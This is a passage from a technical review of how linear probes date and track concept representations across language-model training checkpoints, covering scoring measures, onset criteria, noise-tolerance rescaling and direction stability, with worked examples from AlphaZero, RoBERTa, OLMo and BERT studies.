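The standardised gap can still distinguish between checkpoints after accuracy reaches its ceiling. A rise in the gap from 6 to 8 increases accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.997%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred test texts. Tests of how much added noise a probe can tolerate also distinguish between these checkpoints, but they need their own correction for the scale of the hidden states.

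The gap does depend on the direction. In the earlier example with hidden states $(c+u,\ u)$, the mean difference gives a gap of only $2/3$, while the direction $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and makes the gap infinite. In general, the direction with the largest gap is $S^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the group means and $S$ is the average of the two groups' covariance matrices. The largest gap is

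$$G_{\max}=\sqrt{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}.$$

No invertible change of coordinates affects this value, so it avoids the objection about arbitrary scaling.

The largest gap is hard to estimate from a small sample. With 256 training texts in 4,096 dimensions, a researcher can almost always find a direction that gives one score to every text with the concept and a different score to all the others, however the texts are labeled. The scores then have no spread within either group, which makes the gap infinite. The researcher must therefore find the direction using training texts and measure the gap on held-out ones. A more varied collection of texts has a larger spread and a smaller gap, so checkpoints should be compared on the same texts.

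With contrast pairs, a researcher can instead divide the average difference in score within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. This removes variation in score due to the topic the two texts in a pair share. If the differences are Gaussian, $\Phi$ of this ratio is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher.

### Which score suits which question

The choice of score depends on what a study is trying to find out about the concept.

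| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Has the concept become easier to read between two checkpoints? | Standardised gap on the same held-out texts |
| Which of several texts expresses the concept most strongly at one checkpoint and layer? | Projection score |
| How much of what distinguishes a text's hidden state lies along the concept direction? | Cosine after centring, and after standardising if a few dimensions dominate |
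| How strongly does the final hidden state favour one word over another? | Inner product with the difference between their unembedding vectors, without normalising |
| Do two final hidden states favour the same words? | Cosine under the causal inner product |

When a study reports only the average projection score or cosine similarity for texts that contain the concept, readers can't tell case A from case B. They could if the study also reported the average for texts without the concept and the spread within each group. Researchers can calculate both by scoring the hidden states in the same way.

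## Dating when a concept becomes extractable

Scoring the same texts at every checkpoint gives a curve. Researchers usually want to use this curve to date a concept's onset, which is the training step at which a stated measure first meets a stated criterion. They use several criteria, and these can place the onset of the same concept in the same network thousands of steps apart. The date also depends on choices unrelated to the network's training, such as how many texts the probe learns from.

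### Five dates from one curve

The table below shows a hypothetical probe's accuracy on a balanced set of held-out texts. Each checkpoint comes after twice as much training as the previous one, and the last row gives the rise in accuracy between them in percentage points.

| Step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 60% | 71% | 76% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
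| Rise per doubling | – | – | 8 | 11 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The most common criterion for onset is the first training step at which probe accuracy crosses a threshold. The choice of threshold is arbitrary, but it changes the result. The onset is step 1,000 with a threshold of 60%, step 2,000 with 70%, and step 8,000 with 80%.

A second criterion is whether the probe beats a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. Suppose this lexical baseline scores 75%. Its score stays the same throughout training because it doesn't use the network. Suppose also that the probe first beats it at step 4,000. Before then, the researcher could have classified the texts at least as well without the network.

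A third criterion looks for the steepest rise per unit of log training time. Between checkpoints $t_k$ and $t_{k+1}$, with accuracies $a_k$ and $a_{k+1}$, the slope is

$$\frac{a_{k+1}-a_k}{\log_2 t_{k+1}-\log_2 t_k}.$$

Between steps 4,000 and 8,000, accuracy rises by 14 points, the largest gain for any doubling of training steps. On a linear time scale, the steepest rise is between steps 500 and 1,000, at 16 points per thousand steps, compared with 3.5 between steps 4,000 and 8,000. A logarithmic scale suits networks that change fastest at the start of training, but it leaves out step 0 because zero has no logarithm.

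Another way to date a concept is to find the first checkpoint that reaches a given share of the run's best score. Here, 97% of the best score is an accuracy of 92.2%, and the first checkpoint to reach it is at step 16,000.

| Criterion | Onset |
|---|---|
| Steepest rise per step | 500–1,000 |
| Accuracy of at least 70% | 2,000 |
| Accuracy above the lexical baseline | 4,000 |
| Steepest rise per doubling of training | 4,000–8,000 |
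| At least 97% of the best accuracy | 16,000 |

Of these criteria, the lexical baseline is the most useful for deciding whether the network adds information beyond the words themselves. The steepest rise marks when learning was fastest, regardless of the level reached. The share of the best score marks when learning was nearly complete, but that date depends on when training ends. If this run had stopped at step 4,000 with a best score of 76%, the onset by this criterion would also have been step 4,000.

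### Earlier studies of chess, language and trustworthiness

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mapped in detail when and where concepts become readable in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Each concept was a function of the board position. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops, and others were elaborate, such as the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives the position.

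They fitted a linear probe for every concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, using positions from the same collection of human games. For concepts with a continuous value, they trained the probe on 100,000 positions and measured $r^2$, the share of variation it could predict, on 30,000 others. Many concepts became easier to extract starting around step 32,000 of a million. Prediction of the Stockfish score improved substantially only after step 16,000 and levelled off at step 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results. Few later studies of this kind have checked whether their results hold across training runs.

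McGrath and colleagues did not turn these curves into single dates, because they saw no clear threshold between an $r^2$ of 0 and 1 at which a concept becomes present. The curves also depend on the layer. After about step 100,000, the probes became worse at reading the balance of material from the later layers, so a researcher who had looked only at the last layer would have seen this concept weaken as the program improved. AlphaZero's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell to a tenth of its previous value after step 100,000. Some of the levelling off and decline around that time may therefore reflect the training schedule.

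Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, applied the idea to RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They repeated its training for a million steps, saved about 62 checkpoints and reported when each score reached 90%, 95% and 97% of its maximum. Linear probes for grammatical properties made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and it never learned many of the reasoning tasks.

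In the tests of facts and reasoning, the model filled in a blank or scored sentences, without any probe. Liu and colleagues also tested grammar without a probe, by checking whether the model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, and most of these scores rose as fast as the probe scores. The difference in method therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in speed.

Their criterion gives a misleading date when the network learns nothing. On a task that asks whether something is always, sometimes or never true, the model scored highest before training began, so it reached 97% of its best score at step 0. The criterion also doesn't account for chance accuracy. In the invented curve, 90% of the best score is 85.5%, which the probe reaches by step 8,000. But 90% of the improvement from chance (50%) to the best score (95%) is reached at 90.5%, which the probe reaches only by step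 16,000.

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, for five aspects of trustworthiness. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes their result as a pattern of fitting and compression, and objects that Qian and colleagues tracked only accuracy, which stops changing early in training.

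### Moral words, sentiment, context and syntax

Reblitz-Richardson dated four properties in OLMo-2 1B, a model with 16 layers. The 37 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, from step 0 to step 36,000. They cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the 2.2 trillion that the finished model saw. Each property has its own set of contrast pairs:

- **Moral words:** 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
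- **Sentiment:** 210 pairs that differ in one adjective, such as "excellent" and "terrible".
- **Moral context:** 200 pairs in which the moral meaning is supposed to depend on several words together. For example, someone lies to her parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" her younger brother.
- **Syntax:** 210 pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error, such as "She handed finished the report".

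The study averages the hidden states over all tokens in a sentence and trains a separate linear probe at each layer. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the mean accuracy of the 16 probes reaches 70%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words.

| Property | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
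| Moral words | 1,000 | 76.0% | 96.0% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 79.0% | 97.6% | 80% |
| Moral context | 5,000 | 70.9% | 76.9% | 63% |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 71.7% | 77.4% | 59% |

The order of the onsets exactly follows the last column. The more easily words alone separate a set of texts, the earlier the probe reaches 70% and the higher it eventually scores. Reblitz-Richardson points this out and concludes that the dates alone can't show whether the network learned to combine words later than it learned the words.

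Defining onset as the point where a probe beats its lexical baseline would give quite different dates. At step 1,000, the moral words probe scored 10 points below its baseline. Its onset on this criterion falls between steps 2,000 and 4,000, by which time its accuracy had reached 94%. The sentiment probe was still about level with its baseline at step 2,000. The moral context and syntax probes had passed their baselines by their published onsets, possibly earlier. The 4,000-step gap between moral words and moral context could therefore be much smaller, or disappear.

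The four accuracy curves also level off at different heights, two near 97% and two near 77%. A 70% threshold falls early in the rise of the first two curves but near the top of the other two. With an 80% threshold, the properties those lower curves track would have no onset. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't know whether the lower ceiling comes from the model or the probe, because averaging over tokens discards their order.

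According to the paper, moral words and sentiment appear suddenly, within one interval of 1,000 steps, while the other two properties appear gradually. Its figures for moral words fit this poorly, because about half of the improvement came after step 1,000. Mean accuracy rose from 59% at step 0 to between 73% and 76% at step 1,000, depending on the analysis, and then to 94% at step 4,000.

### Transfer to new kinds of sentence

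A transfer test gives better evidence that the network represents moral context. The 200 sentence pairs are of four kinds, depending on whether the moral difference comes from the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their distinguishing words. In the finished model, the probe scored 84.8% on average, and a classifier that used only the words scored 59.8%. The probe's scores on the four kinds ranged from 80% to 91%.

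The comparison with a word-counting classifier is weaker than it looks, because that classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while a network probably gives them similar vectors before processing any context. In many of the published examples, the moral version also uses the more pleasant word, such as "protect" rather than "humiliate", "safe" rather than "hurt", or "innocent" rather than "guilty". A probe that detects pleasant words could therefore do well on kinds of sentence that were not in its training data.

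Pleasantness can't easily explain all the results. In the sentences about the person affected, the moral act is giving bread to a "hungry" stranger and the immoral one is giving it to a "wealthy" stranger. The probe still scored at least 80% on these sentences. But we can't rule out that the individual word vectors carry some other useful property, such as need. A fairer baseline would represent each sentence by the average of fixed word vectors. Liu and colleagues included a baseline of this type using GloVe, which gives each word one vector regardless of context.

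Testing transfer to new kinds of sentence also gives an earlier date than testing on ordinary test pairs. The probe's transfer accuracy was 55% at step 0 and 66.7% at step 2,000, above the lexical baseline of 60% from the words alone. It passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off near 82% from about step 9,000. The onset of moral context is therefore step 2,000 if the probe must beat the lexical baseline on transfer, step 3,000 if it must reach 70% on transfer, and step 5,000 if it must reach 70% on ordinary test pairs.

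Oddly, the harder transfer test gives the earlier date, step 3,000 rather than step 5,000, probably because of the choice of layers. The ordinary onset averages all 16 layers, including those that represent moral context poorly, while the transfer test's comparison figure from the finished model, 85.8%, comes from layer 7 alone. If that is the reason, the difference in dates has little to do with the network's training.

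### Saturation and tolerance of noise

Once a probe classifies nearly every text correctly, its accuracy can't show further change. For moral words, mean accuracy had levelled off by step 4,000, when it was 94.2%, and was 95.3% at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson tried to detect later changes by adding random noise to the hidden states of the test texts.

The procedure trains the probe on clean hidden states, then tests it on states with increasing amounts of noise. At each noise level $\sigma$, it adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of each test state. The critical noise, $\sigma^*$, is the lowest tested level at which accuracy falls below 60%. The paper calls a layer with a low $\sigma^*$ fragile.

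A short calculation shows what this measures. Let $m$ be the distance of a correctly classified hidden state from the probe's hyperplane. Noise moves the hidden state towards or away from the hyperplane by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probability that it stays on the correct side is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. If every test text has the same distance, accuracy falls to 60% when $m/\sigma = 0.253$, and therefore

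$$\sigma^* \approx 4m.$$

Probes at two checkpoints can both classify every text correctly even if the distances from the hyperplane are twice as large at one checkpoint, which would also double the critical noise. The distance also grows if the network represents the concept in more coordinates. When $k$ coordinates each equal $+1$ with the concept and $-1$ without it, the best hyperplane is $\sqrt{k}$ from each group.

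The test is coarse because it tries only the levels 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Critical values of 4 and 8 would both be recorded as 10. The first version of the analysis stopped at 10, so the late layers seemed to stay at the maximum. When 30 and 100 were added, their tolerance rose to 44 and then fell back to 10. The table shows the results for moral words.

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean $\sigma^*$, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
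|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

These figures seem to show substantial hidden change after accuracy levels off. Tolerance falls to a quarter of its peak, and a large difference develops between early and late layers.

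### The correction for scale

The distance $m$ has the same units as the hidden states, so if they all double in length, the probe tolerates twice as much noise even though the concept is no easier to read. Reblitz-Richardson later checked for this and found that the typical size of a coordinate (its root mean square) grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. The same noise was therefore a much larger disturbance in an early layer.

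The corrected analysis divides the hidden states at each layer and checkpoint by their root mean square, retrains the probes and then adds the noise. The late decline disappears, and mean critical noise rises from 13.8 to 15.0 between steps 4,000 and 36,000 instead of falling from 18.3 to 4.7. For moral context, the raw value falls from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy levels off, while the corrected value rises from 4.1 to 5.9.

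Rescaling also removes most of the difference between layers. At step 36,000, the raw tolerance of the late layers was 7.1 times that of the early ones, but after rescaling the ratio stays near 2 throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining difference is real. Rescaling gives the layers' hidden states the same overall size, but their distributions may still differ in shape, which also affects how much harm the noise does.

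The paper treats scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers and recommends raw noise levels for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. Its own results contradict this. Raw tolerance fell in the early, middle and late layers, while the average rescaled tolerance stayed level. That can happen only if the hidden states within layers shrank during training. The ratio of raw to rescaled tolerance fell from 1.3 to 0.3, which suggests that they shrank roughly fourfold. Researchers should therefore rescale when comparing checkpoints too.

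This correction does not affect the accuracy onsets or the transfer result, because neither uses the noise levels. One comparison between models also still holds, but only barely. Reblitz-Richardson trained three versions of the model further from the checkpoint at step 1,000: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on ordinary text by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three, but the version trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the difference. The remaining gap between the fables and the repeated statements was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, and each version had only one training run.

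These checkpoints no longer support the claim that noise tolerance reveals continued development during the original training. The representation may have kept changing after step 4,000, since the test relied on one average over a coarse set of noise levels, which showed no clear trend. The standardised gap between the groups would be a better measure for such a test.

### Texts, seeds and checkpoints that shift the date

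**The number of training texts.** A probe trained on few texts estimates its direction poorly, so it reaches a given accuracy later in the model's training. A mean-difference probe puts a share of about $\Phi(s/\sqrt{s+g})$ of new pairs in the right order, where $s$ is the strength of the concept relative to the noise and $g$ is the number of dimensions per training pair. The table shows how strong the concept has to be for this share to reach 70% in the 2,048 dimensions of OLMo-2 1B.

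| Training pairs | $g$ | $s$ needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4.3 |
| 192 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 0.7 |

If $s$ doubles from one checkpoint to the next, increasing the number of training pairs from 32 to 192 moves the onset more than one checkpoint earlier, and increasing it to 2,048 moves the onset earlier by more than one checkpoint again. The effect is even larger for PCA, which doesn't find a concept at all below its detection threshold. The probe for moral words used 192 training pairs, whereas McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 positions for every concept, so the two studies would differ in how early they could detect the same concept.

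A small test set makes the accuracy curve noisy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a follow-up with the same 37 checkpoints, trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, and tested them on as few as 8 to 16 texts per concern. Even a perfect score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

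Using only the best layer makes the problem worse, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is usually too high. In the untrained network, the best layer's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 75% across the six concerns, although mean accuracy in the follow-up was 51%. A researcher who used the best layer and a 70% threshold would have dated fairness to step 0.

Noise also biases the first crossing towards early dates. Suppose true accuracy stays at 68% for five checkpoints and each measurement has a standard error of two points. Each measurement then has a 16% chance of reaching 70%, and if the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. Using the same test texts throughout correlates the errors, which lowers this figure. A simple precaution is to require two or three successive checkpoints above the threshold.

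The measured onset varies with the random seed. Reblitz-Richardson split the pairs for moral context into training and test sets in four different ways, each with its own starting weights for the probe, and found onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The published onset of 5,000 is where the average of the four curves crosses 70%, and none of the four runs had that onset. Syntax, measured with a single split, has an onset of 6,000, which is within the range for moral context, so the data don't show which of the two became extractable first.

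Other measures can be more sensitive to the probe's seed than accuracy is. In the follow-up, a run without a fixed seed produced false jumps in the cosines between the six directions at every fifth checkpoint, although the accuracy curve was smooth. Fixing the seed removed the jumps. This seed affects only the probe, so to measure how much the date varies between networks, researchers have to train the network more than once, as McGrath and colleagues did.

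The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely an onset can be dated. In the OLMo study, an onset at step 1,000 means only that the probe reached 70% between steps 0 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues saved checkpoints often during the first 12,800 steps but only every 20,000 steps later in training, so they could date the onset of grammar much more precisely than that of facts.

Evenly spaced checkpoints make the steepest rise per unit of log time especially unreliable. Steps 35,000 and 36,000 are only 0.04 doublings apart, so a chance increase of one point between them counts as 25 points per doubling, compared with a real rise of 14 in the invented curve. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the slope over a full doubling or by fitting a smooth curve first.

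Training steps aren't comparable between runs with different batch sizes (the number of examples in each update). The original RoBERTa recipe used 125,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, while Liu and colleagues' adaptation used a million steps of 256, so step 80,000 in their run comes after as many examples as step 10,000 in the original. For language models, the number of training tokens is a better unit, although the learning rate also affects how much a network changes per token.

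An average over all tokens includes the hidden state at the word itself, while the hidden state at the last token does not. This helps the probe recognise individual words, but if only one token in ten carries the concept, averaging reduces that signal to a tenth. We would therefore expect the average to give an earlier date for "betrayed" than the last token, which can only reveal the concept once the network has learned to carry the meaning forward to it.

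McGrath and colleagues trained every probe by the same procedure, so any change in accuracy must come from AlphaZero's hidden states, as they argued. But the hidden states may have changed only in scale. The procedure penalises large weights to keep the probe simple. If the hidden states double in length, the probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, so the penalty has less effect and accuracy may rise. For each probe, they chose the penalty's strength from two or three values, which only partly corrects for this. Rescaling the hidden states before training the probes would remove the problem.

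### A trace of training order

A probe may also detect when a network was last trained on something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use facts from its earlier training. They then split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

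Afterwards, they asked the model about these people with a new type of question and averaged the hidden states for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy depended on the layer and the token and was especially high at the end of the invented name and at the last token.

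When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the groups, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for longer moved it further in that direction. The trace faded slowly, and the probe still scored about 63% (chance is 50%) after 30 more passes through all six groups in mixed order. Differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence didn't fully explain the result.

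A change in the training data could create a false onset for a concept. Suppose the texts about betrayal resemble fiction and the neutral texts resemble news, and the developers add a large amount of fiction just before a checkpoint. A probe could then separate the two sets by how recently the network had seen similar material. Accuracy would jump at that checkpoint, and a researcher might conclude that the network had just learned about betrayal.

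A probe may separate two sets of texts by when the network saw similar material in training, rather than by the concept, but nobody has shown that this happened in any study of concept onset. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on separate blocks of data, while language models usually see their data in mixed order. When they mixed all six groups of data from the start, probes for training order performed at chance. Liu and colleagues also shuffled their training data before each pass. The risk is greater when developers change the mixture of texts during training, as they often do near the end. Contrast pairs that share a topic and style reduce the risk, because the network will have seen material like both texts at about the same time.

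### What to report with an onset

Readers can compare two onsets only if they can tell how each researcher obtained the date. A paper that reports one should give:

- the measure, the criterion and the reason for choosing it
- the layers and token positions, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
- the number of training and test texts, and how the researcher kept related texts from appearing in both
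- the scores of a lexical baseline and of the untrained network on the same test texts
- the last checkpoint before the onset as well as the onset itself, in both steps and tokens
- the range of onsets over several splits and seeds, and over several training runs if they exist
- any change in the learning rate or the mixture of training data near the onset
- the full curve, so that others can apply a different criterion.

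The full curve matters most because readers can calculate most of the other dates from it. If the measure is selectivity, they need the curves for both the real and the control task.

The published onset for moral context in OLMo-2 1B is step 5,000. Onset here means the first step at which probes trained on 160 pairs of sentences reached a mean accuracy of 70% across all 16 layers. In the one training run tested, this happened between steps 3,000 and 7,000, or after about 6 to 15 billion tokens, depending on how the data were split. Using the words alone gave an accuracy of 63%.

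## Whether the concept direction stays the same during training

Linear probes trained on the same concept at two checkpoints can both score 90% and still have different directions. This matters when reusing a direction from one checkpoint at another, or when claiming that the network refined a representation instead of replacing it. The usual test is the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine can mean that the concept's direction has changed, but it can also come from noisy estimates or from a change that affects all the hidden states alike.

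### The cosine between two checkpoints

Let $\hat v_s$ and $\hat v_t$ be the estimated concept directions at training steps $s$ and $t$, for the same layer and token position. If both have length 1, their cosine is $\hat v_s\cdot\hat v_t$, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers who use PCA or K-means must fix the signs of the two directions before comparing them. Taking the absolute value of the cosine also works, but hides a real reversal.

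The cosine between two unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 for $d=4{,}096$. By that standard, a cosine of 0.1 would be clear evidence of a relationship.

The standard is too lenient for real hidden states, which vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. If 100 dimensions contain nearly all the variation, two unrelated concept directions will typically have a cosine of about 0.1. A better baseline is to give the texts random labels, keep the same labels at both checkpoints and compute the cosine between the two mean differences. If this cosine is 0.6 on average and the cosine for the concept direction is also 0.6, the concept direction has moved about as much as an arbitrary difference between texts.

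### How noise mimics rotation

Each estimated direction combines the true direction with an error. Let $a_s$ and $a_t$ be the cosines between the estimates and the true directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ at their own checkpoints. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to each other, and

$$\cos(\hat v_s,\hat v_t)\approx a_s\,a_t\,\cos(v_s,v_t).$$

If the true direction has not changed and each of the two estimates has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the estimates have a cosine of only about 0.25 with each other, so they appear to be about 76 degrees apart.

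The bias is worst early in training, when the concept is weakest. The table below uses the mean difference, computed from 256 new contrast pairs at each checkpoint, in 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each. As before, the strength $s$ is the squared length of the concept's shift relative to the noise in one coordinate. The true direction is the same at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Strength $s$ | Cosine with true direction | Cosine with previous estimate |
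|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

A researcher who plotted the last column would probably report that the direction turned quickly at first and then began to settle. Many real curves have this shape, so ruling out noise is worthwhile before looking for another explanation.

Splitting the contrast pairs into two random halves, A and B, allows a correction. At each checkpoint, the cosine between the two halves' estimates, $r_t=\cos(\hat v_t^A,\hat v_t^B)$, is approximately $a_t^2$, because the true direction is the same for both. Dividing by these values gives

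$$\cos(v_s,v_t)\approx\frac{\cos(\hat v_s^A,\hat v_t^B)}{\sqrt{r_s\,r_t}}.$$

When $r$ is 0.25 at both checkpoints, a cosine of 0.25 between them gives a corrected cosine of 1. A cosine of 0.10 gives a corrected cosine of 0.4, which suggests that the direction really changed.

The formula compares half A at one checkpoint with half B at the other because the same texts can produce the same error at both checkpoints. If the sentences about betrayal in half A happen to be longer than their partners, using half A at both checkpoints would add length to both estimates and raise the cosine. The correction does not remove the effect of a length difference that runs through the whole data set. It also fails when $r$ is close to zero. At the first checkpoint in the table, each half would contain 128 pairs and the expected value of $r$ would be 0.03, only twice the typical cosine between unrelated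 directions. The corrected value would be close to meaningless, and the researcher would need more pairs.

### When the whole coordinate system turns

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, with a concept along the first and tense along the second. By the next checkpoint, every hidden state has rotated by 90 degrees and the later weights have rotated to match, so the network's outputs are the same. The concept's direction has changed from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. This comes from a rotation of the whole space rather than a change specific to the concept, which is still at right angles to tense. The distances between the hidden states of different texts are also unchanged.

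Researchers use several methods to deal with such changes, and they remove different things.

**Principal angles** compare subspaces instead of single directions. A probe for ten classes defines a subspace, and the same subspace can have many different sets of axes. Let the columns of $Q_s$ and $Q_t$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The principal angles are

$$\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i,$$

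where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $Q_s^\top Q_t$. If two concepts exchange directions within the same plane, both angles are zero. But if the plane itself turns along with the rest of the space, the angles record that as a change.

**Procrustes alignment** finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps one checkpoint's hidden states onto the other's. The rows of $H_s$ and $H_t$ are the centred hidden states of the same texts at the two checkpoints. The method minimises $\lVert H_sR-H_t\rVert^2$ over all matrices $R$ that preserve lengths and angles. The solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $H_s^\top H_t$. The researcher then compares the aligned concept direction $R^\top v_s$ with $v_t$. If their cosine is close to 1 but the cosine between $v_s$ and $v_t$ was low, the concept direction moved with the rest of the representation.

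This alignment needs many more texts than a concept study usually has. In 4,096 dimensions, 256 random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can map them almost exactly onto 256 unrelated random vectors. A direction computed from the same texts would then seem perfectly preserved. There should be several times as many alignment texts as dimensions, and they should not include the contrast pairs.

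**Representation-similarity measures** compare all the hidden states at once. Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction at each checkpoint such that the texts' scores along the two are as highly correlated as possible, then repeats this for further directions. SVCCA first discards the directions in which each set of hidden states varies least. Linear CKA compares the patterns of similarity between texts:

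$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert H_s^\top H_t\rVert^2}{\lVert H_s^\top H_s\rVert\,\lVert H_t^\top H_t\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. These measures also mislead with small samples. For two unrelated sets of 256 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, CKA is about 0.94.

| Measure | What it compares | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Two directions | Their lengths |
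| Principal angles | Two subspaces | The choice of axes within each |
| Cosine after Procrustes alignment | Two directions | A rotation of the whole space |
| SVCCA | All hidden states | Rotation and overall scale |
| Linear CKA | All hidden states | Rotation and overall scale |

SVCCA and CKA are not very informative about any one concept. If a concept accounts for 1% of the variation, its direction could change completely and barely affect either measure. Most studies of concept formation can address their question more directly by aligning the checkpoints with Procrustes and then computing the cosine between the concept's directions. Tracking the cosines between several concepts within each checkpoint needs less computation, and rotating the whole space leaves these cosines unchanged.

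### Subspaces in BERT

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (*Subspace Chronicles*, 2023) measured principal angles throughout the training of five copies of BERT with different random starting weights. The published checkpoints covered two million steps, but the first one after the start was at step 20,000, when scores on many tasks had already stabilised. They therefore repeated the first 20,000 steps of training and saved 29 more checkpoints of each copy. They fitted linear probes to all 290 checkpoints for nine tasks, including part of speech, topic and sentiment.

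Most scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The subspaces changed quickly over the same period and kept changing after the scores had levelled off.

| Comparison | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints, steps 1,000 to 10,000 | About 45° |
| Successive checkpoints, end of training | 5° to 20° |
| Same starting weights, slightly different training data | About 60° |
| Different starting weights, same training data | Over 80° |

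The angle expected by chance depends on the size of the subspace. Wang and colleagues note that a random subspace of $k$ dimensions captures on average a share $k/d$ of any fixed variation, so two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768 dimensions have principal angles of about 83 degrees. Copies with different starting weights therefore had nearly unrelated subspaces, although their probes scored about the same and the information was detectable at similar depths. Concept directions from separately trained networks can be meaningfully compared only after alignment.

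The 45-degree changes within one run are harder to interpret. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained their probes on a learned weighted mixture of all the layers. The weights shifted towards the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then back towards higher layers until about step 10,000. Some of the angle may come from this shift between layers, and some from noise while the concepts were weak. The angle also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so 45 degrees between checkpoints doesn't tell us how fast the direction changed.

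Comparing tasks at a single checkpoint gives better evidence of a change that isn't a rotation, because rotating the whole space can't change how much two tasks' subspaces overlap. The subspaces for part of speech and for grammatical dependencies overlapped strongly from the start. Overlaps between related tasks generally grew early in training, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened by the end.

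### Harmfulness directions in OLMo

Maruyama and Pace followed single directions through a much larger model in an unreviewed 2026 report on the online forum LessWrong. They used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights through pretraining and the later training that turns it into an assistant. The harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails data set and fell into seven categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, with 1,000 training prompts each. The harmless prompts came from the Alpaca data set. For each category and checkpoint, they took the mean difference at layer 15, chosen because it worked best in the finished model.

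At the first checkpoint, these directions already separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance is 0.5. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the early directions mostly represented vocabulary. If such a direction later changes, the network may have replaced a representation of vocabulary with one of harm, rather than rotating an existing representation.

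The cosines between checkpoints were high within each of three periods (the main part of pretraining, late pretraining, and the assistant training) and lower between them. The pattern was nearly the same for all seven categories, and the average hidden state of the harmless prompts moved at the same times. Maruyama and Pace conclude that changes to the whole representation account for most of the movement, but they leave open whether these changes are rotations.

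Some of this synchrony is unavoidable because all seven directions are computed by subtracting the same harmless average. When that average moves, all seven change at once. They also share whatever stylistic differences exist between BeaverTails and Alpaca. A fairer test would use seven harmless sets, each matched to one category in style and topic.

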